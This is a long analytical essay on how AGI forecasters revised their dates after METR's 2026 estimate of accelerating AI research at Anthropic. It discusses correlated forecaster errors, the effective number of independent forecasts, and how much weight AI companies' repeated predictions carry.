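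Mowshowitz objects in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that many of the November updates were overdue. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is when AI systems build better AI systems.) He points out that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up about six weeks before METR's report. He thinks forecasters should have believed the companies' own accounts sooner, though he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

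If he is right, the revisions show underreaction. But the AI Futures Project made its previous forecast in August, before Anthropic released that figure, and published nothing between that forecast and the next one that could have reflected it. Its public record would look the same even if it had updated within a day of the release in September. The objection is stronger against people whose October forecasts still ignored the figure.

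### Other individual forecasters

An April 2026 compilation of individual forecasts suggests that many other people changed direction when Kokotajlo and Lifland did. It covers people who had forecast AGI at least twice, with specific dates and some statement of uncertainty. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their dates earlier. In 2025, most moved their dates later, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone in the compilation who made a new forecast between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier.

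The compiler warns that definitions of AGI differ between people, and sometimes between one person's own forecasts. To make the chart readable, the compiler also rounded every forecast to one of four dates and estimated 80% ranges for people who had expressed their uncertainty in other ways. The unanimity of early 2026 is also weak evidence of how many people kept their earlier views, because people who have changed their minds have more reason to publish a new forecast than people who haven't.

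The compiler took this pattern as a reason to expect forecasts to keep moving in the same direction, and to update immediately. Anyone who followed that rule at the end of 2025 would have moved their dates later, just before almost everyone moved theirs earlier.

Wiblin writes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that he was finishing the research for a video on why experts' dates for AGI were getting later when opinion reversed. He attributes the reversal mainly to Claude Opus 4.5, which convinced many programmers late in 2025 that AI agents could handle substantial projects. His best single indicator of progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from about 40 benchmarks and shows no slowdown and recovery matching these changes in opinion. The index began rising two to three times faster in September 2024 and has kept roughly that pace.

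Wiblin concludes that moods about AI have swung somewhat independently of the technology. If so, part of the 2025 shift towards later dates was noise or overreaction. The index doesn't settle this, because forecasters may have had sound reasons for the shift that a benchmark average can't show, such as doubts about whether AI could handle messy real-world work. Wiblin thinks the gap between tidy and messy tasks remains one of the largest open questions.

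His best-known example also shows the difference between a change of opinion and a revised forecast. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said that making them work would take another decade. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. His view of agents had clearly changed, but he gave no new date, so the change can't be included in a series of median forecasts.

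Some forecasts are revised without any new event. In a comment on the April update from the AI Futures Project, one reader gave early 2031 as a median for the full automation of AI research and said their views fell between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking more closely, the reader decided that this was inaccurate, moved to slightly later dates and remarked that their views "aren't that stable on reflection". Most forecasters probably have similar second thoughts before they publish, and those changes go unrecorded.

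### Surveys, panels and platforms

Surveys of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 gave median dates 13 years apart for machines that outperform humans at every task. The median for full automation of labour moved 48 years, from 2164 to 2116. These figures come secondhand from a report by Sarma and colleagues, which language models mainly drafted and people checked.

Each survey had its own sample, so the shifts don't show how many researchers changed their minds. Chance differences between samples are unlikely to explain a shift as large as 13 years. If answers had a standard deviation of 40 years and 1,000 people replied to each survey, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of 1.8 years. But larger samples don't correct for a change in the kind of people who respond, such as a higher share who work on language models.

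Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues report that different wordings can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition of the milestone stays the same, which is as much as the median moved between the two surveys. Comparing the surveys is therefore safe only if both used the same wordings in the same proportions. The forecasts for different milestones also fit together poorly. The surveyed researchers' median for automating all labour was 69 years later than their median for machines that outperform humans at every task. Some of that gap could be the time businesses need to adopt the technology, but it is long enough to suggest that many respondents did not base their dates on a single coherent view.

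In January 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) updated its probabilities for AGI. The new figures were a little higher than the earlier ones, which were 32% by late 2042 and 73% by 2100. The group's membership had hardly changed, making this close to a true panel, so most of the increase must reflect changed opinions.

Each member's change was not necessarily separate evidence. Samotsvety's forecasters had discussed the same report on AI over several weekly meetings, and some had probably only skimmed it. The group also notes that members who find AI interesting or important may have been more likely to take part. This could make both forecasts unrepresentative, but it matters less for the change between them if the same people chose to take part both times.

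Metaculus offers more frequent data from a changing membership. It has separate questions for a weaker and a stronger form of general AI, and Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts under these definitions have fallen from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025. The wait would shorten by a year every year even if the expected date stayed the same, but that can explain only a small part of the 45-year fall.

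The Metaculus record also shows how easily a reader can find a trend in such a series. In an online discussion of the median date for AGI, one participant fitted a straight line to the forecasts from the start of 2022. On that line, the median moved 16 years earlier per year and would match the current date on October 31, 2023. Another participant saw a single steep revision early in 2022, followed by almost no movement. Both descriptions fitted the data reasonably well, but the first implied that AGI would arrive within months, while the second gave no reason to expect further revision.

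### What the series can test

By April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland had each changed their median nine times since their first recorded forecast and reversed direction only twice. So few reversals suggest that they respond too slowly to new information, but could also be due to chance. Nine revisions offer only eight chances to reverse, and a forecaster whose revisions were equally likely to go either way would reverse at most twice about 14% of the time.

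The two records together contain four reversals in 16 chances, which would have a probability of about 4% if the forecasters were independent. But both forecasters began moving their dates later in 2025 and earlier again in early 2026, partly for the same reasons and partly because they had influenced each other. The second record therefore adds much less evidence than eight independent chances would, and the combined evidence is weaker than a 4% probability would imply.

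A regression also fails to show reliably that Kokotajlo's revisions predict one another. Regressing each revision on the one before, without allowing for a general drift, gives a slope of 0.52, which would mean that half of each revision tends to repeat in the next. The two 20-year revisions in 2020 account for most of that slope. Without the two medians that Lifland inferred from probabilities, the slope falls to 0.21, with a standard error of about 0.47, so the true value could easily be zero or negative. The regression also treats every revision alike, although the intervals between his forecasts range from two months to more than two years.

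Comparing the size of the revisions with the forecaster's stated uncertainty is more informative. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put Kokotajlo's probability of Automated Coder at 10% by January 2027 and 90% by April 2030. If the distribution were normal, this 39-month range would imply a standard deviation of about 15 months and a variance of about 230. His median had moved by about 17 months in April and 8 months in August, and the squares of these movements total about 350. A good forecaster's squared movement should on average match the fall in variance, so his variance in January should have been about 580, the sum of these two figures. That implies a standard deviation of 24 months and an 80% range of about five years.

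If Kokotajlo's range in January was about five years wide, he revised his forecast in 2026 about as much as his uncertainty implied, but far too much if the range was only two years wide. The calculation is rough because his distribution has a long tail of late dates and the published figures are medians rather than means.

Judging revisions against the width of a forecaster's range works even less well for Lifland, whose 80% range in August ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Almost any revision looks small against a spread of 43 years. His range is that wide because he allows for very late arrival, and its width is a poor guide to how far his median should move in one quarter. For a forecaster like him, changes in the probability of arrival by a fixed date are a better measure.

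Before METR's report, even the group's most aggressive model-based distribution, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. thezvi attributes a probability of about 4% to Kokotajlo himself, but the figure came from the model with his inputs, and his personal probability may have been higher.

A large revision after such a surprise is consistent with good forecasting. If there is a 4% chance of news that would move a forecast date 24 months earlier, and a 96% chance that the date will instead move one month later, the expected change is zero. An observer would usually see small postponements, with an occasional large move to an earlier date.

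The surprise should also reduce confidence in the model. Suppose Lifland and colleagues had given a 10% chance that their model was seriously wrong, and that a better one would have given a 30% chance of an acceleration this large, compared with 4% under their model. After the acceleration, the odds that their model is seriously wrong would be (0.1 × 0.3) to (0.9 × 0.04), or 0.83, a probability of about 45%. They looked for reasons why their model had failed but reached no strong conclusion. This doubt affects the February 2027 date more than the simpler extrapolations, because that date comes from the few simulated futures in which the model happened to match the new estimate.

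How surprising the observation was depends on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, so the bottom of METR's range would have been close to his forecast. Singling out this one figure also involves some hindsight, because the model made predictions about many quantities. Among 25 unrelated predictions, on average one should have an outcome that had only a 4% chance.

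The group has published its full distributions online since January 2026, so a researcher could track the probability that Automated Coder arrives by a fixed date and test it for excess movement. But if each revision moves the probability by 15 percentage points, it would take 133 revisions to reach the minimum total movement that Augenblick and Rabin suggest. Three authors who each update every quarter would need 11 years to make that many, even if no two of them ever responded to the same news.

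## When many forecasters move together, how much evidence is that?

On November 5, 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. Within days, several prominent forecasters moved their dates for advanced AI earlier. They were all reacting to that one report, some of them wrote their new forecast together, and few could have seen most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. Counting them as a growing consensus would therefore overstate the evidence.

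### METR's report

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They wanted to know whether its models were improving faster, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and what might stop it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews. Anthropic also gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, and surveys of how much AI helps its employees.

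METR's central estimate is that the pace in October 2026 is twice the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4.

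METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It gave little weight to employees' estimates, which ran as high as a 12-fold speedup. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the estimates came from informal Slack polls, and that one person working faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR also warned that the index might exaggerate real improvement, because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that Anthropic's earlier progress might have been unusually slow.

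Outsiders can check little of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's team disagreed about it. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

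### Who moved, and by how much

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts of Superhuman AI Researcher and named the report as their biggest source. Mowshowitz collected their reactions, and several others, on his blog, thezvi.

| Forecaster | Earlier view | View after the report | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher around 2030 | 2027 | Mainly METR's estimate |
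| Daniel Kokotajlo | 50% chance of it before 2029 | Likely in 2027 | Mainly METR's estimate |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board member | No date given | AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months | Reacting to METR's report |
| Benjamin Todd | No date given | AI leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 | Anthropic's figures on automation |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Had already made his large revisions | Only minor changes | AI companies' earlier statements |

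Only Lifland and Kokotajlo forecast the same milestone both before and after the report. Lifland moved by about three years and Kokotajlo by at least one. They wrote the update together, with four other authors. Christiano's warning concerns a different event, and we have no earlier date from him to show how far he moved. The group therefore provides only two measurable revisions, both from the same document.

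### Was the evidence already public?

Mowshowitz's objection that many of these revisions were overdue depends on how much forecasters could have known earlier. Some relevant evidence had been public for months. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before automating all of it.

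Neither of these anticipated the November finding. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration it reported to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The shift to these models began in 2024, so METR's baseline period already includes most of it. METR's criticism in May concerned a gap in Anthropic's argument and included no estimate of the speed-up.

The companies' own figures were closer. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. By November, Anthropic had also published an estimate of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased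 models.

A forecaster who had accepted Anthropic's published figure of 1.7 should have revised only slightly on reading METR's 1.9. Lifland and colleagues based their forecast on a 1.7-fold speed-up that they attributed to AI. That fits METR's 80% share of a twofold acceleration if the share applies on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Applying the same share to Anthropic's figure would have given 1.5, so forecasters could have anticipated a good part of the surprise before November.

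METR's work was still useful to readers who distrusted Anthropic's figures, because METR had analysed the data itself, ruled out an obvious alternative explanation, and seen evidence which Anthropic wouldn't publish. But METR's 1.9 and Anthropic's 1.7 are not independent measurements, because both come from Anthropic's version of the index. METR's work therefore confirms the analysis much more than the scores.

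If Mowshowitz is right, the revisions reflect even less new evidence than their size suggests. When someone moves a forecast three years earlier, news may account for one year of the change and facts they had neglected for the other two. If several people did this in the same week, they would seem to be reacting to a very large discovery.

### The limited value of dependent experts

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out how much a decision-maker gains by consulting experts who tend to make the same mistakes. They treated each estimate as the true value plus a normally distributed error, and allowed the errors to be correlated. They calculated how many independent experts would leave the decision-maker as certain as a given number of these experts would.

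When all the experts are equally accurate and their errors are equally correlated, the effective number of forecasts measures how much evidence they provide together. Ten forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.6 provide as much evidence as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6, independent ones. A hundred would provide as much as less than 1.7. The 0.6 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured this correlation for forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive.

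Adding an eleventh forecaster of the same kind would raise the effective number from 1.56 to 1.57, while adding an equally accurate one whose errors were unrelated to everyone else's could raise it to 2.56. Reaching 2.56 would require giving the newcomer 39% of the weight. A simple average of all eleven would give the newcomer 9% and raise the effective number to only 1.9. Someone who wants to know whether METR's report justifies earlier dates should therefore look for a forecaster who used other evidence, even if that forecaster is somewhat less accurate, before adding another who read the report.

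Forecasters' errors can become correlated because they use the same data, defer to one another, or reason with the same model. All three causes were present in November.

### Shared data

Suppose that the error in METR's estimate shifts every forecast date by nine months, and that each forecaster's own interpretation typically adds an unrelated error of six months. One forecaster then typically misses by about 10.8 months (the square root of 9² + 6²), and the average of ten forecasts misses by about 9.2 months. Adding more forecasters who rely on the same report can't bring the error below nine months, because averaging reduces only the errors from their separate interpretations.

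Forecasters depended heavily on METR before November too. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, assembled a record of 62 AI systems, with evidence up to August 12, 2026. Of its 71 substantive quantitative results, 52 came from one METR programme that measures time horizons. Sixteen sources appeared at least once, but Costa calculates that the record is as concentrated as one with 1.85 equally represented sources.

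That figure is the inverse of the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the sources' squared shares. METR's share of 73% contributes 0.536 to the total of 0.542, and 1/0.542 is 1.85. The figure measures concentration and doesn't estimate how errors correlate. If all the results from one source had the same error, and different sources had unrelated errors of similar size, a simple average of the 71 results would be as accurate as 1.85 independent results. Weighting each source equally would be more accurate, but these sources measure different things, so averaging all of them would not make sense.

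Costa's audit is a single-author preprint that describes its record as "an audit sample, not a census". He chose systems partly to relate training compute to METR's time horizons, so METR was bound to feature prominently. The 52 METR results also seem to be two for each of 26 systems, one for tasks the system completes half the time and one for tasks it completes 80% of the time. Counting each system once would cut METR's share to 26 of 45 results, or 58%, and raise the effective number of sources to about 2.9. This record depends heavily on one programme, but the audit doesn't show that 73% of all evidence about AI progress comes from METR.

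A change in a shared measurement can move many forecasters at once even if AI has not changed. Costa compared the old and new versions of METR's time horizon using seven systems measured on both. On a logarithmic scale, scores rose about 1.2 times as steeply on the new version, so a trend that doubled every 5.5 months on the old version would double about every 4.6 months on the new one. Every forecaster who switched to the new version would then have a reason to forecast earlier dates. With only seven systems, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.02 to 1.39, so the effect might be negligible or much larger than estimated.

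The November forecasts used a different measurement, so a flaw in METR's time horizon tasks would not necessarily have affected them. They depended instead on Anthropic's data and METR's judgement. OpenAI provided the nearest thing to a separate check later that month, when it published research on its own progress. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI released richer data than METR had been able to, and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure.

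OpenAI's result doesn't show that METR was wrong about Anthropic, because the companies may be progressing at different rates. Also, only one company has to reach a milestone such as Superhuman AI Researcher for it to be met. But if AI assistance reliably doubled the pace of research, OpenAI should have seen a larger effect, since its employees use AI heavily too. A reader who treats OpenAI's result as one piece of evidence against a dozen forecasters who cite METR gives it too little weight.

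### Deference

Forecasters also learn from one another's conclusions. Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt when he chose a doubling time for coding uplift. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, his estimate of current uplift also took into account a private figure from Greenblatt. Greenblatt's judgement therefore influenced two of the three inputs to Kokotajlo's date, and a reader who also consults Greenblatt would count some of that judgement twice.

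Deferring to capable colleagues is usually sensible, but it can make a group's average worse. Suppose two forecasters make unrelated errors of about 12 months each, and one then moves halfway to the other's date. The new date is the average of the two original dates, so its typical error falls to 8.5 months. A reader who now averages the two published dates gives the colleague's original view three-quarters of the weight, because that view also makes up half of the other forecast. This average has a typical error of 9.5 months, so the reader would have done better to use the deferring forecaster's date alone.

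*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on what happens when people see one another's answers. The researchers asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about geography and crime in Switzerland, and paid them for accuracy. Each student answered every question five times. Between attempts, some saw no other answers, some saw the group's average, and some saw everyone's individual answers.

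Students who saw information about others' answers moved closer together, but their group's combined estimate did not become reliably more accurate. The right answer also became more likely to lie near the edge of the group's range or outside it, so the spread of their answers was a poorer guide to how wrong they might be. Yet the students became more confident. People who see their peers converging on 2027 could also take the convergence as confirmation, even though part of it comes from those peers influencing one another.

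The students exchanged numbers without reasons and received no new facts. AI forecasters publish arguments and data, which can correct mistakes as well as spread them, so the harm from mutual influence may be smaller. But many of them belong to a close community. Mother Jones reports that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and was among those who voiced alarm after its report. People with such ties probably hear one another's views before they publish. The ties don't show that anyone deferred, and people in regular contact can still disagree for good reasons.

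### Agreement between methods

A single group can also produce several forecasts by different methods. The AI Futures Project used three methods (time horizons, coding uplift and revenue) to forecast when Automated Coder would arrive, and took their agreement as a somewhat encouraging sign that its forecasts were robust.

However, each method sets only one quantity in the group's model, the effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) that an Automated Coder would need. The rest of the model, including how fast effective compute grows and how much AI accelerates research, is the same for every method. Suppose each method adds its own unrelated error of 12 months to the date, and the rest of the model adds a shared error of another 12. The errors of the three dates then correlate at 0.5, and the three dates together provide as much evidence as 1.5 independent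 forecasts.

Very close agreement can even be a reason for suspicion. If three methods had unrelated errors of about 12 months each, the earliest and latest dates would typically be about 20 months apart, and all three would fall within three months of each other only about 2% of the time. When methods this uncertain agree closely, they may be more accurate than they seem, or the forecaster may have chosen inputs for one with the others' results in mind. Kokotajlo chose his inputs before working out the dates, but the same general view of AI progress could still have shaped all the inputs.

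METR's report partly tested the August model, because even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up as large as METR reported below 4%. If METR is roughly right, parts of the model were wrong, and agreement between the three methods could not reveal the error because all three used those parts. The model may still have been sound if the true acceleration was near the bottom of METR's range.

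Lifland and colleagues used a wider set of methods for their new forecast.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives | Main input |
|---|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only simulations that fit METR's estimate | February 2027 | METR's estimate |
| Steady improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 | Recent pace of AI progress |
| Growing uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | Capabilities index, assumptions about uplift |
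| Trend in Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | Anthropic's published figures |
| Trend in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 | Estimates by people using AI |
| Tom Davidson's simplified model | Some time in 2027 | Assumes that better software alone can sustain runaway progress |

The dates span about 16 months, so the methods don't simply reproduce one answer. Several of the methods overlap, though. The existing model also informed the choice of plausible settings for the research taste extrapolation, and self-reported uplift can enter two of the methods. Davidson's model uses less of this evidence, but it gives a date in 2027 only if its main assumption is true, and that assumption is disputed.

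The overlap extends to forecasters outside the group. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal research data and noted that the result agreed with other methods. Lifland and colleagues' extrapolation of automation levels appears to use the same figures. Todd's result is a useful check on their arithmetic, but if Anthropic's figures overstate how much work AI does, both dates will be too early.

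### AI systems as forecasters

Forecasters can also consult several AI systems, but the systems' opinions may not be independent. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested this with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which come from three companies. He asked each system for a probability on the same 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions with known outcomes. He then subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from each probability and correlated the systems' errors across the questions.

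The average correlation between two systems was 0.77. At that correlation, three forecasters provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones. Some systems may have learned outcomes during training, so Spiro flagged the questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence, about 27% of the total. Without those questions, the correlation was 0.78. He cites earlier research in which errors typically correlated at 0.1 to 0.3 between people.

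The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how many avoidable mistakes the systems share, because no forecaster can foresee everything that will decide a question. Suppose every question has an even chance of resolving yes, and two forecasters each report 50% plus unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors, calculated as Spiro does, would correlate at 0.86 because both forecasts are too low when the answer is yes and too high when it is no. The comparison with people is also uncertain unless the earlier research used similar questions and measured errors in the same way.

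Other results do point to a common bias. All three systems overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. The correlation doesn't reflect this because it leaves out each system's average error. The Metaculus community was much more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three systems.

Spiro also looked for signs that AI systems had influenced human forecasters. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the community's forecasts moved slightly towards the systems' answers. But they also moved towards the true outcomes, and once he allowed for that, he found no significant effect. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated, so it is weak evidence that there was none. The systems he tested are also much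 older than those available in late 2026, and newer ones may share different errors.

### When moving together is right

Forecasters who respond to the same good evidence should move in the same direction. If METR's report was reliable, a forecaster who ignored it to stay independent would have made their forecast worse. Suppose five people each give a milestone a 20% chance, and METR's report triples the odds. All five should move to 43%. A reader who started at 20% and had not seen the report should follow them to 43%.

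A reader who counted each person's revision separately would mistakenly move to 98%. It would also be a mistake to dismiss the revisions as herd behaviour and stay at 20%, because the report would be good evidence even if only one person had read it.

Other people's reactions can help a reader who has already studied the report. Experts may notice errors in it, know whether similar measurements have misled people before, or see consequences that METR did not mention. Reactions from people who were inclined to reject its conclusion are especially informative, since those people had more reason to look for flaws. Mother Jones found that some observers who had been sceptical of such warnings partly changed their minds, while one sceptic of runaway progress objected that the report "is missing too much". If many critics examine the published analysis and find nothing wrong, a reader should trust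 it more, although the critics still can't vouch for the evidence that Anthropic removed.

### Separating people's own views

Forecasters can make their agreement easier to interpret by publishing two figures. One is their own impression, based only on the evidence they have examined themselves. The other is their overall view, which also takes into account what other people think. The overall view is usually the better guide for someone relying on one forecaster. Someone combining several forecasters should use their impressions, because combining overall views would count some people's opinions more than once.

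Kokotajlo came close to this in August by disclosing that he had deferred to others. But he did not say what doubling time he would have chosen alone. Even without his colleagues' influence, he might not have chosen the 3.6 months in Anthropic's staff surveys.

People can't easily reconstruct their own impression after hearing what others think, so it is more reliable to write it down beforehand. A panel could collect each member's forecast before any discussion. After METR's report, for example, an organiser could have asked forecasters for their dates as soon as they had read it, and again a week later. Their first answers would have shown how differently they interpreted the same evidence, and any changes a week later would have given some idea of how much they influenced one another.

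Forecasters who form their impressions separately will still share any error in the data they all use. To isolate that error, each forecaster could give three dates, one assuming a true acceleration of 1.3, one assuming 2 and one assuming 3. Readers could average the dates within each case, since the forecasters contribute separate judgement there, and then weight the three averages by how likely they consider each case. The uncertainty about METR's estimate would then enter the calculation only once, however many forecasters took part.

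### Estimating correlation from past errors

The effective number of independent forecasters depends on how correlated their errors are, which a researcher can estimate from milestones whose outcomes are known. For date forecasts, the researcher takes forecasts that two people made at about the same time, subtracts the actual date from each, and correlates the differences across milestones. Using only milestones that have arrived would bias the estimate, because it would leave out those that were expected around the same time but haven't happened yet. A fairer sample includes every question whose deadline has passed, whether or not the milestone arrived.

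Those are yes-or-no questions, so the researcher should calculate the correlation separately for milestones that arrived and those that did not. This removes the distortion that unforeseeable outcomes cause in Spiro's figure, and it matches the condition for independent evidence. Some correlation will remain if certain questions are harder for everyone, and that correlation is a real limit on how much a reader gains by combining forecasts.

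A small sample of milestones gives only a rough estimate of how strongly forecasters' errors correlate. If two forecasters' errors correlate at 0.6 across 20 unrelated milestones, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.82. Ten such forecasters could be worth between 1.2 and 3.4 independent ones. AI milestones often arrive early or late together, which widens the interval further.

Revisions are available before anyone knows the outcome, but when two forecasters both move their dates three years earlier on the same day, only the outcome can show whether they were correcting a shared mistake or making one. Until enough milestones have been decided, readers can try several values for the correlation. Ten forecasters provide about as much evidence as 2.7 independent ones at a correlation of 0.3, 1.6 at 0.6 and 1.2 at 0.8. The higher correlations are more plausible for people who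 read the same redacted report in the same week.

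## How much weight do AI companies' repeated predictions carry?

People who run AI companies can see systems that outside forecasters can't, because their staff use new models months before the public does. On thezvi, the forecaster Peter Wildeford says that companies also run their own models with perhaps 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users get, so employees can do much more even with the same system.

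Companies also partly control whether their predictions come true. A company that announces a date can move staff and computing power towards meeting it, decide what counts as success, or slow down. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September 2026 for the industry to improve its models more slowly. If Anthropic slows down and then misses a date, that won't show it was wrong about what was technically possible.

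Finally, companies have a stake in what people believe about AI, since predictions of rapid progress can attract investors, customers and staff. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, argues that Musk's predictions are often wrong and always in the direction that raises his companies' share prices. Company leaders can also have motives other than money. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously.

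### Forecasts, targets and restatements

A company's target is what it is trying to achieve, which may differ from what it expects to happen. In October 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that "we may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. The Information nevertheless called the same dates a "very specific prediction". A company can sensibly aim for a date it has only a 30% chance of meeting, if doing so gets more done. The target shows where the company will put its effort, but readers can't work out from it how likely the company is to meet the date.

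OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had its AI research intern, and Altman repeated the claim at a developer conference on September 29 (discussed in Constantin 2026, *We now have an AI research intern*). Anyone who had read the first announcement learned almost nothing from the second.

A company's repeated prediction is evidence only if the company would have been less likely to repeat it after bad news. Suppose a company would repeat its date 90% of the time if the work were on schedule and 30% of the time if it were badly behind. Hearing the date again should triple the odds that the work is on schedule, for example from an even chance to 75%. If the company would repeat the date in either case, the odds shouldn't change. A useful clue is whether the company has ever postponed a predicted date well before it arrived.

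Anthropic has repeatedly restated its forecast of "powerful AI", meaning systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields. In March 2025, it wrote on its website that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. In its submission to the White House the same month, Anthropic (2025) wrote only that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", which is consistent with thinking those dates unlikely. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* reports that co-founder Jack Clark confirmed roughly the same view that September. When an interviewer asked Amodei in January 2026 whether he stood by the timeline, he said he didn't think it would turn out to be "that far off", according to A Letter a Day.

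These are four statements of one forecast. Amodei's answer may have been a small revision, because it allowed for some delay, but he gave no new date.

### The dated statements

The table covers two OpenAI targets and the main predictions by Amodei, Anthropic and Musk. Several of the verdicts come from outsiders. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examines Amodei's claim about code. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades prominent public predictions, though the site names no author.

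| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Later changes | Outcome and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Target: automated research intern | September 2026 | None | Met, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Target: "true automated AI researcher" | March 2028 | Restated September 2026 | Open |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in "three to six months" | June to September 2025 | Amodei later applied it to Anthropic and some other companies | True, according to Amodei; probably false, according to Redwood Research; missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
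| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | None | Too vague to mark right or wrong |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Expects powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "Not that far off", January 2026 | Open |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human", probably | End of 2025 | Replaced by later dates | Missed, according to Marcus and AI Forecast Ledger |
| Musk, August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | End of 2027 or 2028 for all fields, September 2026 | Open |

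### Who decides whether a prediction came true

The only success in the table is OpenAI's automated research intern, and OpenAI itself judged it a success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment.

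The prediction would probably have failed if its definition had required the system to work alone for the equivalent of several days, rather than "under human direction". Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In a follow-up, also called *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimated that by October its agents could complete 35% of such tasks on their own, up from 13% in March. The prediction's success is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI can predict its own progress, and weaker still that it will meet its 2028 target. Fortune (2026) describes the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions, a much harder test.

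Whether Amodei's prediction about code came true depends on which of at least three readings we use. He spoke of code in general, and on that reading he was clearly wrong in September 2025. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave the prediction an F when The Information asked it that month. Soon afterwards, Amodei said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this by saying that it held on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research estimated that AI wrote closer to 50% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared software. The share was higher if single-use scripts also counted.

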